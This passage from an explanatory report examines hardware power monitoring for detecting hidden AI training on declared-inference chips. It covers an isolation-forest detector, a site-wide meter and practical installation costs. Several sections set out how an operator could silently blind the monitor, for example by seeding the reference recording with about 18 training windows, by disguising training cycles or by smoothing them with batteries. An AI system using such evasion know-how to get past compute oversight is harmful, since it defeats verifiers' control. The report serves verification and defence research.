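| Decode only | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | 164 of 188 episodes began with an alarm already on | Loud |
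| Decode only for fitting; decode and idling for the threshold | No alarms | All 188 episodes missed | Silent |

With the decode-only recording, the alarm is on almost all the time that the GPU is idle, because idling looks nothing like decode. This makes the monitor useless, but inspectors can see that something is wrong.

The monitor fails silently because the forest has not learned what idling looks like, yet idling makes up half of the recording that sets the threshold. Idle windows get very high scores, and only 5% of the recording may score above the threshold, so the threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786 to match the idle scores. Hidden training now scores below it. The monitor stays quiet on declared work, as a working one would. The mismatch could result from an honest oversight.

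An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by running some training during the recording. Suppose the second part contains *n* windows of declared work and the verifier lets a share *α* of it lie above the threshold. Training usually scores higher than declared work, so training windows can fill that whole share once their number, *k*, reaches

*k* = *αn* / (1 − *α*)

With *n* = 340 and *α* = 5%, *k* is 17.9. Kimpson found that 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds in a recording of about half an hour, were indeed enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden run, training alongside the declared inference. The threshold rose to roughly the lowest score of ordinary training, and the hidden run scored slightly below that, presumably because the GPU was also running inference.

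A stricter limit on false alarms makes the monitor easier to blind. If the verifier allows only 1% of the declared windows to exceed the threshold, four windows of training are enough to blind the monitor.

If the first part contains training, however, the forest learns to treat training as normal. Kimpson added 50 windows of ordinary training to the 680 used for fitting, making training 7% of the total. The detector then flagged no windows in a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged every window in a LoRA run.

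An operator that is allowed to do some training and declares small fine-tuning jobs would have to include them in the reference recording. Larger, undeclared jobs of the same kind could then look normal. The method therefore seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared for inference only.

### Checking the monitor

A verifier can test a monitor by running training on the operator's chip and checking that the alarm goes off. This quickly exposes the silent failure caused by idling. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged all of them.

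The same test would not expose the monitor corrupted by 18 windows of training, which missed the hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Nor would a LoRA test run reveal that the monitor had learned to ignore full fine-tuning. Kimpson concludes that a test run has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even if not to build it, and the monitor could still miss a disguise that nobody has thought of.

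It would be better to keep training out of the reference recording. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness each recording under conditions where the operator cannot train, and compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check a warhead by comparing it with a template, a recording of a warhead they accept as real, but the hard part is proving that the recorded warhead was genuine.

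The temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart describe is meant to provide that proof, but they acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code they are reading. Recordings from the verifier's own hardware would avoid this difficulty, but Baker and colleagues warn that a hidden back door in the chips could make those recordings misleading too.

### What an alarm means

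An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the GPU did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. The monitor was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. Those programs scored in the same range as training, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training.

The classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same GPU raised no alarms on those programs. A verifier could use the isolation forest to notice undeclared work and a classifier to help decide which alarms to investigate first.

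Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" under the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An anomaly leads to an investigation but does not establish that a state has broken its agreement. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change the work. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors would review the code and either find a violation or update the reference. A company that often changed its models or software could trigger many reviews without breaking any rule.

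### One meter for a whole site

A meter on a data centre's main power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power readings, because companies keep real measurements of large sites private. In their simulation, one job uses 90% of the site's peak AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The operator declares that the main job is inference, and the verifier must determine whether it is really training.

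The detector looks for the cycle of computation and communication in large training runs, which repeats about once a second:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It finds the strongest path from one piece to the next, with a penalty for large changes in frequency.
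4. It reports training if the average strength along the path is above a threshold that 1% of simulated inference recordings exceed.

Following the path matters because a slow chip or congested network can change the length of each training step. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle, but only 23% when the cycle varied moderately. The path-following detector detected at least 96% of runs, even with the largest changes simulated.

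Two power readings a second were enough for detection, provided that each reading averaged power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues also measured what an operator loses by hiding training. They simulated eight types of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the detector still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. Only one type hid more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings. This type did not slow the chips, but it made the training less effective. In tests with a 30-million-parameter language model, reaching the same result took 93% to 267% more computation.

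If that held for large models, a run that normally needed 10^25 operations would need at least 1.9 × 10^25. At the site with 20,000 H100s, it would take nearly 8% of a year's chip-hours instead of 4%, which would be harder to hide in the compute accounts. But the test model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the penalty might differ at that scale.

Monitoring for longer catches more disguised runs, but not all of them. Against the best disguise, a test that combined successive recordings caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour and the 87% mentioned earlier within a day. For nearly all of the remaining runs, the evidence did not grow over time, so this test would probably never have caught them.

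In their simulation, Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the hidden run is a large part of the site's work. The smallest share of peak power they tested was 20%. A year-long run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 4% of the 20,000 H100s, so the results do not show that a site-wide meter would detect it. Meters on individual racks would be more likely to detect it.

Innocent causes can produce a similar cycle. In the simulations, regular bursts of user requests and the chips' power controls looked like training at least 97% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of such signals for each site, as physicists searching for gravitational waves do with known sources of interference.

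A large enough battery could cause the opposite problem by smoothing the training cycle out of the main meter's readings. A site may install one to protect the electricity grid from sudden changes in demand. A second meter on the battery would still record the cycle, because the battery has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

### What it would take to install the sensors

Unlike telemetry, readings from outside sensors never pass through the operator's software, so the operator can change the signal only by changing what the chips or the power supply do. The drawback is that the verifier has to install and maintain equipment on site.

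Baker and colleagues point out that giving every data-centre AI chip its own sensor would mean making and installing millions of them. The H200s in the probe experiments were plug-in cards with their own power cables, but many chips in large clusters sit on a shared circuit board, where there may be no separate cable to clamp. Even on the H200, the probe missed the current that the card drew through its slot.

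The amount of data is also a problem. At 200,000 readings a second and two bytes per reading, one probe produces about 35 gigabytes a day, and 20,000 probes would produce nearly 700 terabytes. A small computer beside each probe could reduce this by keeping only the 25 numbers that describe each window. As with analysis on the chip, that would protect trade secrets but leave inspectors less to examine. It would also give the verifier another device to secure.

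Baker and colleagues borrow several security practices from nuclear inspections. Inspectors could read the sensors' records on site while the owner watches, so the devices would not need an internet connection. The owner could take apart a random sample of the sensors to look for hidden functions. Tamper-evident packaging and cameras would protect the verifier against tampering, and inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

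It is not yet clear how well these methods work beyond a single chip. Both probe studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, and neither recorded training across several GPUs. The site-wide study covers many chips, but only in simulation. Kimpson also did not test disguises that adapt to the detector, or the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to catch.

A commercial operator would declare a long list of work, which adds to the difficulty. If it served 20 models on two types of chip, the verifier would need 80 sets of recordings for prefill and decode alone, each made over several days. Scher and Thiergart expect a few popular models to occupy a large share of the chips, so inspectors could start with those. But even a small unrecorded share of a large site's chip-hours could hide a run above the EU threshold, so the verifier would have to check most of the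 remaining work another way, such as by rerunning some of the jobs.
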